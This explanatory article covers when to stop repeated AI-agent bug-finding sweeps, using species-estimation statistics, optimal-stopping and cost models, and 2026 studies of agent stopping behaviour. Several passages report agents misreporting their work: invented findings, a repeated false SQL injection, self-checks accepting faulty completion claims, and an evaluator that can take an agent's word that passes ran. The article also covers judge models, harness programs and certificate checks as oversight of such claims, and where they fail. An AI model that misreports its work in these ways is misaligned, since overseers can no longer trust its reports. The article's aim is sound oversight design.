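The argument also concerns the accumulated list, not any single run, because each new run can report the same real bugs again. Based on the fit, Luna's hundredth run would report about 2,640 findings, only 55 of them new. Even if all 55 were false, they would make up 2% of that run's report. When the panel of model judges checked a sample of 100 findings from Luna's first run, it confirmed 85, rejected 10 and couldn't decide on 5.

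### When errors look like new species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they identify species from DNA, because copying errors can look like new species that each turn up once and never again. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors affect a common stopping rule.

A coverage-based stopping rule waits until estimated coverage reaches a target, and 99% is a typical one. Coverage is the share of all individuals in the population, seen or unseen, that belong to species already on the list. The estimate is close to one minus the share of observations that are singletons, meaning species seen exactly once. If a share q of observations are errors that each look like a new species, singletons always make up at least about that share, so estimated coverage stays below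 about 1 − q and a rule with a target of 1 − q or higher never stops. For example, if 2% of a sweep's reported findings are invented and each is different, estimated coverage can never reach 98%, however many passes the sweep runs.

If an agent invented findings at a constant rate, the number of new findings per run would level off above zero. The list in the PROBE fit is also endless, but new findings make up a shrinking share of each run, from about 11% in the tenth to 2% in the hundredth, so estimated coverage eventually approaches 100%. Ten runs can't rule out a constant rate of invention in Luna's case, because a steady 50 invented findings per run would be hard to notice while each run still adds about 300 new findings.

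### Stopping on the largest unseen frequency

Colombi and colleagues propose a different goal. The team chooses a frequency ε and stops once it has, say, 95% confidence that no unseen finding has a frequency above ε. In a sweep, a finding's frequency is its chance of appearing in one run, which is its detection probability if it is real. For an ε of 0.1, the team could report 95% confidence that its list includes every instance the set-up reports in more than one run in ten. Any number of rarer instances may remain.

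Amichai Painsky had earlier treated the case in which each sample is one observation, such as a single animal. The 2026 paper, which he co-wrote, extends the approach to samples that each contain many observations. Sweeps require this extension because each pass returns a whole list.

Let S be the average number of distinct findings per run, which equals the sum of each finding's probability of being reported in a run. At most S/ε findings can have a probability of ε or more, since otherwise the sum would exceed S. Each of those has at most a (1 − ε)^r chance of being missed in all r runs. The chance that any of them is still unseen is therefore at most (S/ε)(1 − ε)^r, and the team does enough runs to bring this bound below 5%.

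| Detection probability to cover (ε) | Passes to cover one particular instance | Passes to cover all, with 11 findings per pass | Passes to cover all, with 132 findings per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 32 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 74 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 164 | 213 |

Eleven findings per pass matches the shell-command sweep, and 132 is Luna's average per repository. Covering everything above a threshold takes more passes than covering one particular instance, because when there are many instances, the passes are more likely to miss at least one by chance. The estimate of S can be rough, because doubling it adds only about seven passes at an ε of 0.1.

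One-off errors do little harm to this rule. They add to S, but their frequencies are tiny, so the rule doesn't require finding them all. Colombi and colleagues simulated four communities of 1,500 species, with up to 0.5% of observations turned into errors. They aimed to find every species present in at least 0.5% of samples. In at most 0.5% of simulations, their rules stopped before finding all of these target species. In three of the communities, a 99% coverage rule stopped too early at least 97% of the time. In the fourth, where many species were very rare, it missed none of the target species but took far more samples than necessary.

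The paper proves the bound for a number of samples fixed in advance, so checking it after every pass can raise the error rate above the permitted 5%. Error rates in the simulations stayed far below 5%, so repeated checking did no harm there. A team can avoid the problem by choosing a cautiously high S before the sweep and using the formula to fix the number of passes.

The bound is also cautious because it has to hold for every possible set of frequencies. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gets smaller bounds by first fitting a model to the data. One of its models is the stable-beta process that Paina and colleagues used.

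One example is a police investigation of the 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia. Investigators monitored 47 meetings and identified 118 people, nearly 40% of whom appeared only once. Each meeting corresponds to a pass, and each person to a finding. New names were still appearing, so waiting for a meeting without one would have been a poor stopping rule. But the stable-beta model gave a 95% probability that no unidentified member attended more than about 12% of meetings. The better of the two cautious bounds put that limit at 15%. For a threshold of 15%, the model would have let investigators stop up to ten meetings sooner.

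With Luna's fitted values, the same formula gives a bound of 0.62 after ten runs over all 20 repositories, and the simple calculation gives 0.68. Ten runs therefore can't rule out an unseen finding that Luna would normally report in six out of ten runs. The 0.62 bound is valid only if the stable-beta process describes the findings well.

### What to do about an endless list

The most direct remedy is to verify findings before counting them, although a lenient verifier can still let the confirmed list grow forever. Some findings are also hard for anyone to judge. The researcher who graded 180 PROBE findings was unsure about 43 of them, and the panel of models confirmed 35 of those. A team should decide beforehand whether such cases count as instances.

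A cheaper filter is to keep only findings that appear in at least n of r runs. On average, 57% of one Luna run's findings also appeared in another run, and 63% of one Muse Spark run's, so even n = 2 removes a lot. Paina and colleagues measured the effect against the bugs that maintainers later fixed:

| What the team keeps | Recall | Precision against the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| One Muse Spark run, on average | 15.9% | 4.8% |
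| Everything in any of five Muse Spark runs | 26.7% | about 4% |
| One Luna run, on average | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Only findings in all ten Luna runs | about 2% | 10.5% |

The two "about" figures are rough calculations from the number of findings in each list. Keeping every finding gave higher recall than any single run of any model in the benchmark, and keeping only unanimous findings gave higher precision. But even the strictest filter raised Luna's precision only by half, and it lost most of the recall.

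The filter can't separate hard instances from invented ones, because both appear rarely. An instance with a detection probability of 0.05 has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, but only a 9% chance of appearing at least twice. In the shell-command sweep, requiring two reports would therefore discard most of the stored-input holes that the agents found. Repetition doesn't prove a finding true either. Claude models wrongly reported the same SQL injection in all 25 of Snyk's runs on one application. When missing an instance would have serious consequences, it makes more sense to send rare findings to a verifier than to delete them.

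Requiring each finding to appear in a fixed number of runs also doesn't make the list finite, because rare findings eventually repeat. By the Luna fit, about 4,500 findings appear at least twice in ten runs, and about 8,000 do in 40. For the list to settle, the required number has to rise with the number of runs. A list of findings that appear in at least half of the runs would settle at around 2,000.

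When a sweep keeps producing new findings, a team can reach and honestly state the goal of finding every instance that its set-up reports in at least one pass in ten. This threshold, like the number of empty passes, should suit the hardest kind of instance to find that matters. Planted examples of that kind can show whether their detection probability is above the threshold. If they turn up in only one pass in fifty, the one-in-ten guarantee doesn't cover them, and the team needs a better prompt or a different search method.

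## Weighing the next pass against its cost

A search can keep finding real instances long after it stops being worth the money. Under an optimal stopping rule, the team continues as long as it expects the next pass to be worth more than it costs. This rule works even when new findings never run out. To apply it, the team needs a forecast of the next pass's yield, the cost of a pass, and the cost of leaving an instance in place. It can forecast the yield from the overlap between runs or from a discovery curve.

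### Looking one pass ahead

The simplest rule compares stopping now with running one more pass and then stopping. Statisticians call it the one-step look-ahead rule, or the myopic rule. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the textbook that contains the proofreading exercise, explains when the rule can be trusted.

If running one more pass and then stopping is better than stopping now, the team should run it, because at least one plan is better than stopping. If it is worse, stopping now can still be a mistake, because a longer search might be better. Suppose a search is worth 1 if the team stops now, 0 if it stops after one more pass, and 2 if it stops after two more. A team that looks only one pass ahead will stop now and get 1, when two more passes would have given it 2.

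A condition from Chow and Robbins (1961) rules this out. A problem is monotone if, once stopping beats one more pass, it still does so at every later stage, whatever the later passes find. To see why the rule is then optimal, suppose the harness allows at most ten passes and stopping beats one more pass after the sixth. Stopping also wins after the ninth, so nobody should run the tenth. This means that after the eighth pass, the ninth would be the last. The choice is then between stopping and one more pass, and stopping wins again. The same argument works backwards to show that stopping after the sixth is optimal. Searches without a cap need further conditions, which the proofreading problem meets.

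### The proofreading problem

Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky applied optimal stopping to proofreading in 1982. Suppose each pass costs c, and each instance left at the end costs v. After n passes, the expected total cost is nc plus v times the expected number of instances left. Another pass adds c and removes the instances it finds, so it lowers the expected total cost only if v times the number it is expected to find exceeds c.

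To forecast the yield, the model assumes that the number of instances has a Poisson distribution with a known mean L, and that each pass finds each remaining instance with probability p. An instance survives n passes with probability (1 − p)^n. Randomly sorting a Poisson number of items into two groups, here found and missed, produces two independent Poisson numbers. The remainder therefore has mean L(1 − p)^n, however many instances the passes have found. The next pass should find a share p of these, so the team stops at the first n for which

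L(1 − p)^n × p × v ≤ c.

The left side falls with every pass and doesn't depend on the results, so the problem is monotone and the rule is optimal. The team can calculate the number of passes before it starts. With L = 20, p = 0.5 and v = c, it should run four:

| Passes run | Expected remainder | Expected yield of the next pass | Expected total cost, in units of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
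| 1 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 5.63 |

The search ends with 1.25 instances left on average, because finding them would cost more than leaving them. If a missed instance cost 100 times as much as a pass, the best number of passes would rise only to ten, since each pass halves the number of instances left.

Chow and Schechner (1985), in *On stopping rules in proofreading*, corrected some of the 1982 results. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, made a more serious objection, which is that errors differ in difficulty. If p varies, the expected remainder is L times the average of (1 − p)^n, and this is larger than the figure the team gets by putting the average p into the formula. In Tierney's worst example, p averages 0.9 and varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1. After four readings,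 the expected remainder is 22 times what the simple formula gives. (Tierney's table lists the standard deviation as 0.05, but the distribution's parameters imply 0.10.)

The corrected rule averages over p, so the team stops when L × E[p(1 − p)^n] × v ≤ c, where E denotes the average. Suppose an application like the earlier one is expected to have ten easy instances (p = 0.9) and ten hard ones (p = 0.05), and a missed instance costs ten times as much as a pass. Using the average p of 0.475, the simple rule ends the search after eight passes, when the estimated number of instances left is about 0.1. The true expected number is 6.6, and the corrected rule continues to the 32nd pass.

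When the distribution of p is unknown, Tierney suggests grouping errors of similar difficulty and tracking each group separately. For a sweep of shell commands, that might mean keeping separate records for direct input and for input that first passes through a database.

### When the count so far matters

The fixed number of passes depends on knowing L. A team that has never audited a codebase doesn't know L, and then the results of the first passes tell it something. Ferguson (1994), in *A Poisson Fishing Model*, compares several assumptions about the number of fish in a lake. The table applies three of them to instances, after one pass with a detection probability of 0.5. In the last column, the team expects about 20 instances but wouldn't be surprised by 5 or 45. (Formally, L has a gamma distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 14.)

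| Found in the first pass | Remainder if there are exactly 20 | Expected remainder if L is known to be 20 | Expected remainder if L is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

If the total number of issues is known, each one found leaves one fewer to find. If the total is uncertain, finding many suggests that the code is worse than expected and that more remain. Most sweeps are closer to the second case, so having already found many issues is usually a reason to continue.

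With the same uncertainty about L, and v = c as before, one-step look-ahead gives a limit for each pass:

| After pass | Stop if the total found so far is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 66 |

This problem isn't monotone, because finding unexpectedly many instances in one pass could make another pass worthwhile again. That hardly matters in this example, because a team that stops after the third pass with 13 instances would expect to find about one more in a fourth pass and would need to find 19 more to justify a fifth.

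### Bugs before release and species in the wild

Dalal and Mallows (1988) used this kind of uncertain total to decide when to stop testing software and release it. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains that their method minimises the cost of testing, plus the cost of fixing all the bugs after release, minus a saving for each bug that testers catch first. The value of a find is therefore the difference in cost between dealing with a bug now and later. In a sweep, that difference is small for a leftover function call that the next build will expose anyway, but large for a security hole that an attacker may notice first.

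When there are many bugs, the team can estimate L by dividing the number found so far by the share that testing should have found by that point. Suppose testers find each remaining bug at a rate μ per day, testing costs f per day, and each early find saves s. Under the look-ahead rule with this estimate of L, the team should stop on day t if it has found at most (f/μs)(e^(μt) − 1) bugs. If μ is 0.1, a day of testing costs $1,000 and each early find saves $500, the team should stop on day 20 if it has found at most 127 bugs. If it has found 200, it should keep testing, because it can expect to find about three more the next day, saving about $1,500.

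According to *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), the costs of testing can include business lost through a late release, while releasing can leave customers unhappy. *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (Dalal and McIntosh, 1994) extends the approach to code that changes during testing. It describes the assumption that code stays frozen as common and usually unwarranted.

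Rasmussen and Starr (1979) had treated a search for new species the same way, with a fixed cost for each observation and a reward for each new species. If the searcher knew the combined frequency of the unseen species, the best rule would be to stop once that frequency times the reward was no greater than the cost of an observation. Since the searcher doesn't know this frequency, Rasmussen and Starr estimated it from the singletons, using Turing's method. According to Ferguson, the rule based on this estimate compared well with the ideal one in numerical tests.

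For a sweep, the equivalent rule is to stop when the number of singletons (findings that only one run reported), divided by the number of runs and multiplied by the value of a finding, is no greater than the cost of a run. A harness that already removes duplicates can check this with one line of code.

### The price of a new finding

Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow repeatedly, at about $161 a scan. The first scan cost $1.20 per finding. Each new finding cost about $5 in the second scan and $9 in the third, and would cost about $29 in an eleventh. These figures exclude the cost of checking the findings.

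The ten scans together cost about $6.60 per distinct finding, but the decision to run an eleventh should depend on the expected cost of each new finding, not on that average. Reports of cheap bug-finding usually give averages. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), agents looked for ways supposedly safe Rust code could corrupt memory. With the full prompt, audits by the more expensive of two models cost about $10 each, or $0.67 per defect that was not yet public. Together, the study's 24 audits, which used both models and several prompts, found 51 distinct causes, 15 of which turned up in only one audit each. Another audit from the same mix should therefore add 15/24, or about 0.6, new causes. If it cost $10, each new cause would cost around $16.

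The same calculation can help a team choose between kinds of pass. One scan of Pillow with GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported 127 findings. A single gpt-5-mini scan covered 78% of them on average. After one gpt-5-mini scan, a GPT-5.5 scan would add about 28 new findings at $32 each, while a second gpt-5-mini scan would add 32 at $5 each. This comparison applies to judging a fixed list of candidates, and an agent that has to decide where to look may benefit more from a stronger model.

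It is less clear whether to repeat a search or extend it. The Rust study suggests that repeating audits is the better use of a budget, though it did not test this, and none of the audits reached their budget limits. But in Kim and colleagues' Windows experiment, GPT-6 Sol found nearly twice as many new flaws in the final third of its long searches as in the middle third. A team could try both approaches on the same part of its code and compare the cost per new finding.

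### Adding the cost of checking

Let y be the number of new findings the next pass should add, q the share of them that are real, k the cost of checking one finding, r the cost of repairing a real one, v the harm that the repair prevents, and C the cost of the pass. The pass is worth running if

y × (q(v − r) − k) > C.

If checking a finding costs more than the average finding is worth, no pass is worth running, and a pass that produces more findings loses more money. If each check costs $50 and a real instance is worth $150 after repair, more than a third of the findings must be real for a pass to make money, even if the pass itself costs nothing to run.

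Checking can also change how the Pillow prices look. The table assumes that a check takes half an hour of someone's time at $100 an hour. It shows the cost of finding and confirming one real flaw, before repair:

| Scan | New findings | Computing cost per new finding | Cost per real flaw if half are real | Cost per real flaw if a quarter are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | $1.20 | $102 | $205 |
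| 2 | 32 | $5 | $110 | $220 |
| 3 | 18 | $9 | $118 | $236 |
| 11 | 5.5 | $29 | $159 | $317 |

The computing cost per new finding rises nearly sixfold between the second scan and the eleventh, but the full cost per real flaw rises by less than half. A fall in precision from one half to one quarter raises that full cost more than nine extra scans do. At these prices, a team that would pay $110 per real flaw but not $159 should probably spend its next hour making checks faster.

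On the PROBE benchmark, computing costs much less than verification. According to the fitted curve, even the 80th run of GPT-5.6 Luna would add about 65 findings for about $15, or $0.23 each, while Paina and colleagues paid $0.86 to verify a finding.

A team should estimate q from the latest new findings, since precision may change as a search continues. In Dong's experiment with repeated code reviews, precision held steady. Each additional percentage point of false alarms came with about 1.65 points of recall, a ratio that barely changed between the second review and the eighth. But Grok 4.7's precision fell sharply over its Windows searches, so a team that used its average precision would have badly overestimated the value of continuing.

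*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) accounts for the costs of security work in a similar way. It separates the costs of generating reports, validating them, proving their impact, preparing fixes, and getting maintainers to review and ship those fixes. It then divides the total by the number of genuine vulnerabilities, because the number of reports is a poor measure of what a campaign achieved. The formulas give averages for a whole campaign, so a team deciding when to stop would have to apply them to the next pass alone.

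### When repairs can't keep up

A finding prevents harm only once someone acts on it, and much of the evidence from 2026 shows that problems are found faster than they are fixed. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, about 4% had been fixed, though some of the reports were probably recent and some fixes may not have been recorded in the ledger.

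Findings can also pile up before they reach a maintainer. Wu and colleagues' system reported 2,933 findings in 14 projects, but 808 of them had not yet been tested in a running program, including 704 in the operating system FreeBSD.

The same pattern appears in ordinary development. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

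Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time for reviewing and releasing fixes to become the scarce resource, especially in open-source projects. Some organisations have kept up. Mozilla, for example, reported fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after building a system that also handled duplicates, triage and patch testing.

Suppose a team repairs ten flaws a week and has 200 confirmed ones waiting. A flaw of average severity found today will wait 20 weeks for repair. If the team ran the pass 15 weeks later and found the flaw then, it would still repair it at about the same time. The later pass would also cover newer code, perhaps with a better model. While the queue is that long, v is close to zero for most new findings.

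The exception is a flaw serious enough to fix before the rest of the backlog. A team with a long backlog can still justify a pass aimed at its most dangerous code. It may also be able to reduce the risk from such a flaw without a full repair, for example by switching off a vulnerable feature. Otherwise it should spend the money on repairs, because repairing more flaws per week also makes future passes more valuable.

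### Finds that lead to more finds

One-step look-ahead counts only what the next pass itself finds, so it undervalues a pass when one find can lead to many others. For example, when an agent discovers that a web address lacks a permission check, a quick search for the same omission may turn up 30 more.

Wu and colleagues describe earlier work in which 135 rules, each covering a known way of misusing code, flagged 22,568 possible violations in the Linux kernel, an average of 167 per rule. Reviewers checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed 246.

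Suppose a pass costs $161 and has a 20% chance of finding one more flaw, worth $500. Its expected value is $100, so under one-step look-ahead the team would stop. But if one new flaw in ten leads to 30 others of the same kind, the average find is worth $2,000 and the pass is worth $400, minus the cost of the follow-up searches. The team can estimate that fraction from its own record of how often past finds led to others. It should run each follow-up search immediately, because waiting for general passes to find the related flaws one by one would cost far more.

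A later pass can also find more errors than the one before it because it catches a different kind of problem. In Calboreanu's audit, the first round mostly found outdated versions and removed features, while the third, which found more errors than the second, mostly found misleading documentation. Suppose a round was worth running only if it found at least three errors, and the team expected each round to find as many as the last. The team would have stopped after the fourth round, although the next three found 13 errors, more than the nine needed to justify them.

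The textbook's remedy is to look further ahead. A team uses the one-step rule until it favours stopping, then checks whether two or three more passes would together be worth doing. This also accounts for preparation, such as building a new testing tool, which may find nothing in the week it takes but make each later pass much more productive.

### Choosing where to search next

Besides running another pass or stopping, a team can usually search a different service, or search the same one with a different method. The real cost of another pass is therefore what the team could have found by spending the same money on one of those searches.

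Ferguson discusses when an animal should leave one feeding patch for the next, and when a fisherman should move to another waterhole. The best time to leave is when the expected catch rate from staying falls below the average rate for the whole trip, including travel time. Ecologists call this the marginal value theorem.

Suppose a company has dozens of similar services with about ten flaws each. Each pass finds 30% of a service's remaining flaws, and preparing a new service for testing takes as much work as two passes.

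| Passes per service | Flaws found per service | Flaws found for the price of one pass, including preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 1.19 |

The team should leave each service after three passes. A fourth pass would find about one more flaw, while spending the same money on new services would find 1.31 on average. If money remains after every service has had its three passes, the team can return to those where a fourth is still worth the cost.

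This reasoning applies to repeated passes over the same material. Ferguson notes that some birds search a patch systematically, never covering the same ground twice, so their catch rate stays level until they have covered it all. An agent working through a ledger for the first time is in a similar position, so a stretch with few findings halfway through is a poor reason to stop unless the rest of the ledger looks less promising too.

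Switching to a different method of checking may be more useful than applying the same method somewhere else. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent-written version of `make`, a tool for building software. It passed its own tests and more than 20 rounds of auditing, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on a few real projects would have exposed this sooner than another audit. For larger programs, the study found that audits had to be combined with manual tests and realistic use.

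### Rare misses with enormous costs

A single value for v hides large differences in how much instances matter. Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, allow each misprint its own detection probability and its own penalty if missed. A team can do the same for a few severity classes by multiplying each class's expected yield by its value and adding the results.

Weighting findings by value can reverse a comparison based on counts. Kim and colleagues valued each Windows flaw at the bounty a company might pay for it. Grok 4.7 found 25 flaws worth an estimated $57,500, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only 19, worth $68,000, at about a twentieth of the cost. Bounties are a convenient source for v, though the harm from an unreported flaw can far exceed the reward for reporting it.

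When the possible loss is enormous, the rule may hardly ever end a search. *When Should You Stop Looking for a Possibly-Extinct Species?* quotes a study by Nicholas Gotelli, Anne Chao and colleagues that applied Rasmussen and Starr's rule to searches for the ivory-billed woodpecker, which may be extinct. The reward for finding this bird is so large compared with the cost of looking that, under the rule, a search should continue as long as any singletons remain.

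The textbook has an exercise that suits a single catastrophic flaw. An object is in a box with some probability, and each search of the box finds it with probability p if it is there. Every failed search makes it less likely that the object is there at all, so the problem is monotone and one-step look-ahead is optimal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an application contains a flaw that would cost $5 million, and a pass costs $500:

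| Detection probability | Failed passes before stopping | Cost of those passes | Chance that the flaw is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79 | $39,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.005 | 339 | $169,500 | 2% |

The harder flaw takes more than four times as many passes, and ten times as much risk remains when the search ends. Both results depend on a 10% figure that is little better than a guess and on a detection probability that nobody has measured for this kind of flaw.

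For a flaw that hard to find, limiting the damage may be a better use of money than searching. Suppose that spending $20,000 to isolate the application would cut the cost of an attack from $5 million to $500,000. The first pass would then have an expected value of $250, half its price, so the team wouldn't search for this flaw. The team's expected loss would be $50,000, compared with about $100,000 after 339 failed passes without isolation.

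## Enforcing the rule and reporting the result

A stopping rule has no effect until something applies it. Suppose the team in the shell-command sweep decides to run at least 14 passes and then stop once two in a row add no confirmed instance. The team can let the search agent decide when to stop, put the rule in that agent's prompt, have a separate model check whether the search has met the rule, or write a program that counts the passes.

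### Four places to put the decision

By default, the working agent decides when to stop, and in benchmarks such agents have stopped both too early and too late. Anthropic also warns of "self-preferential bias", Claude's tendency to favour its own results when judging them. Putting the rule in the prompt takes little effort, but the same agent still has to keep count and decide whether the rule applies.

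Claude Code's `/goal` command has a separate model decide when to stop. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. The other two verdicts end the loop, and Claude Code records "impossible" as a failure. OpenAI's Codex has a similar command, meant for work with a "verifiable stopping condition".

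The evaluating model can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent has put into the conversation. The documentation therefore recommends conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without errors. Claude's output can't demonstrate that every instance has been found. If the agent writes that its last two passes found nothing, the evaluator may accept this whether or not the passes ran properly. A turn limit inside the condition has the same weakness, because the evaluator relies on Claude's report of its progress against the limit.

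A program can do the counting in two ways. A Stop hook in Claude Code runs after every turn and can call a script, which could read the coverage ledger and send the agent back to work while any row is unexamined. The other way is a dynamic workflow, a JavaScript program that starts the agents, receives their results and controls what happens next. Anthropic explains that the script holds the loop, the branching and the intermediate results. For the shell-command rule, the script would keep the list of known findings and a counter, and no agent would need instructions about the rule.

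Claude usually writes this script, so the team should read it before approving the run. Claude Code disables random numbers inside the script, so a random sample of files has to come in as an input. When someone relaunches a stopped run, agents that had already finished generally return their saved results, which don't count as a new pass.

A program that applies the stopping rule by counting findings still relies on models, because they usually decide whether each finding is real and new. The program guarantees only that the same counts always lead to the same decision.

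### Judging correctly without stopping

Agents can recognise that a search has stopped helping and still keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that need two facts to answer, a search tool covering ten paragraphs, and a budget of eight actions. In some runs the tool failed silently and returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful. The original agent never saw this question.

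The models called 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless, but they rarely acted on that. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

An agent might stop because useless results have piled up, or only because time is running out. To separate these causes, the researchers compared decisions at the same step. They took the share of agents that answered when every result so far had been useless, and subtracted the share that answered when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. The difference is positive if agents respond to the buildup of useless results and zero if they respond only to the time left.

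| Who applies the rule of five | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (agent decides freely) | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Agent, with the rule in its prompt | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Agent, shown its count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | – |
| Harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

With the rule in the prompt, two of the four models partly followed it and the other two did not. In the last row, after five useless results, the harness removed every option except answering, so those figures had to be positive. The better evidence for enforcement is that it also raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for these four models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 gained about two points on 100 questions, which could be chance. It was the only model whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence.

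Telling the 7–8B models their budget, and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, raised success about as much as enforcing the rule did, and raised it more for Qwen2.5-7B. But when a tool was failing, those models mostly answered on their last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models waited until the sixteenth action and made about twice as many calls without being right more often. An agent that knows it has 40 passes may likewise use all 40.

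Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on 300 fresh questions and got the same pattern. They had tuned the threshold of five to tools that recover after at most three failures, and they found that the rule could trigger just before a tool that took longer would have recovered.

### What each arrangement saved on coding tasks

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested all four arrangements on bug fixing, using about 6,000 runs by eight open models. They replayed the commands from each run, scored the intermediate versions of the code with tests the agent couldn't see, and calculated the cost of reaching each version. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness.

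| Who decides | What happened |
|---|---|
| Working agent | Ran 18 more commands after its tests first passed, which took 42% of the cost of those runs |
| Working agent, when asked whether to submit | Agreed in 6–7% of 439 cases |
| Working agent, with an instruction to submit once tests pass | Saved 8.4% of the cost |
| Fresh copy of the model, acting as judge | Saved 14.0% |
| Program that stops when the same patch passes twice | Saved 20.8% on the same runs as the judge |

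When the agent chose to continue, its patch was already correct in 61–72% of cases. The program did better than the judge, which did better than the instruction, although the instruction needed separate runs because it changes how the agent behaves.

On 386 new runs, the program cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the share of bugs fixed by 1.0 percentage point. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points. Their margin of error was too wide to rule out a loss of more than two points, so they did not show that the rule preserves quality.

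The effect also varied between agents. Across all the runs, the rule lowered the score by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent but by 2.8 in SWE-agent, a second harness. In SWE-agent, the same model went on to change its patch in 40% of the runs the rule would have stopped, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with the rule, because its later edits broke more patches than they repaired. For several other models the rule almost never took effect, because a program can enforce a rule only if it can detect the event the rule depends on, and these models seldom ran the repository's tests successfully.

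The researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own runs, cut off where the rule would have stopped them. The trained agent then stopped by itself on new tasks and cut costs by 30%. Its bug-fix rate fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points over six training runs, with individual results ranging from 3.1 points worse to 1.2 points better. Fine-tuning on runs cut off at random points instead taught the model to give up, and it fixed only 2.2% of the bugs. Training is less practical for most sweeps because the team needs a model it can fine-tune and has to retrain it whenever the rule changes.

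The replay method may be more useful for a sweep than the rule it was used to test. Ending a search doesn't change the passes that came before, so a team can record 30 passes over an old version of its code and work out what it would have found and spent under each candidate rule. For bug fixing, the researchers calculated that detecting a two-point change in quality takes 56 tasks with replay and about 1,200 with separate runs. A team that picks a rule from such records should still try it on a second codebase, since the rule may have done best on the recorded passes by chance.

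### Refusing an early stop

Stopping too late was the main problem in both of those experiments, but stopping too early usually does more harm in a sweep. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses one check to guard against both errors. The system breaks a question into the facts needed to answer it. After each search, a small verifier model checks whether the text retrieved so far supports each fact, and the system stops searching only when the text supports all of them.

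A 3B search agent usually ran until its budget was gone. The check, using fact lists that a model wrote from the question alone, cut the agent's searches by 2–18% on three sets of questions and barely changed its accuracy. A 7B agent often stopped too early. On HotpotQA, one of the three sets, it stopped with at least one fact unsupported on 511 of 1,000 questions. Making it continue on those questions until the check passed or the budget ran out raised its accuracy from 16% to 32%. Always using the full budget gave 31%, so searching after the check passed did not improve accuracy.

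*When May an Agent Stop?* requires more proof. In the system that Liu (2026) describes there, an agent can declare a task complete only by submitting a certificate that ties every required answer to a recorded tool result. A program then checks that those results exist and concern the right items and dates, and it recomputes each answer from them. In the main test, Liu took 36 small data tasks and introduced eight faults into each, such as a missing answer or a reference to a tool result that didn't exist:

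| Check | Faulty cases accepted as complete, out of 288 | Correct cases refused, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own self-check | 252 | 0 |
| Separate model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| Certificate and program | 0 | 0 |

The score of zero is partly by design, because Liu chose faults that match the program's checks. The separate model still performed poorly, accepting a fifth of the faulty cases and rejecting half of the correct ones. When Liu switched off the check for missing answers, the program accepted all 36 incomplete cases, which are the faults most like an unfinished sweep.

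In a second test, agents worked on new tasks and could respond to a refusal. In 66 runs that started from incomplete work, the certificate system never stopped early, while an ordinary controller stopped early in 40. The certificate system also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92. The extra checking added about one turn and a quarter of a cent per run.

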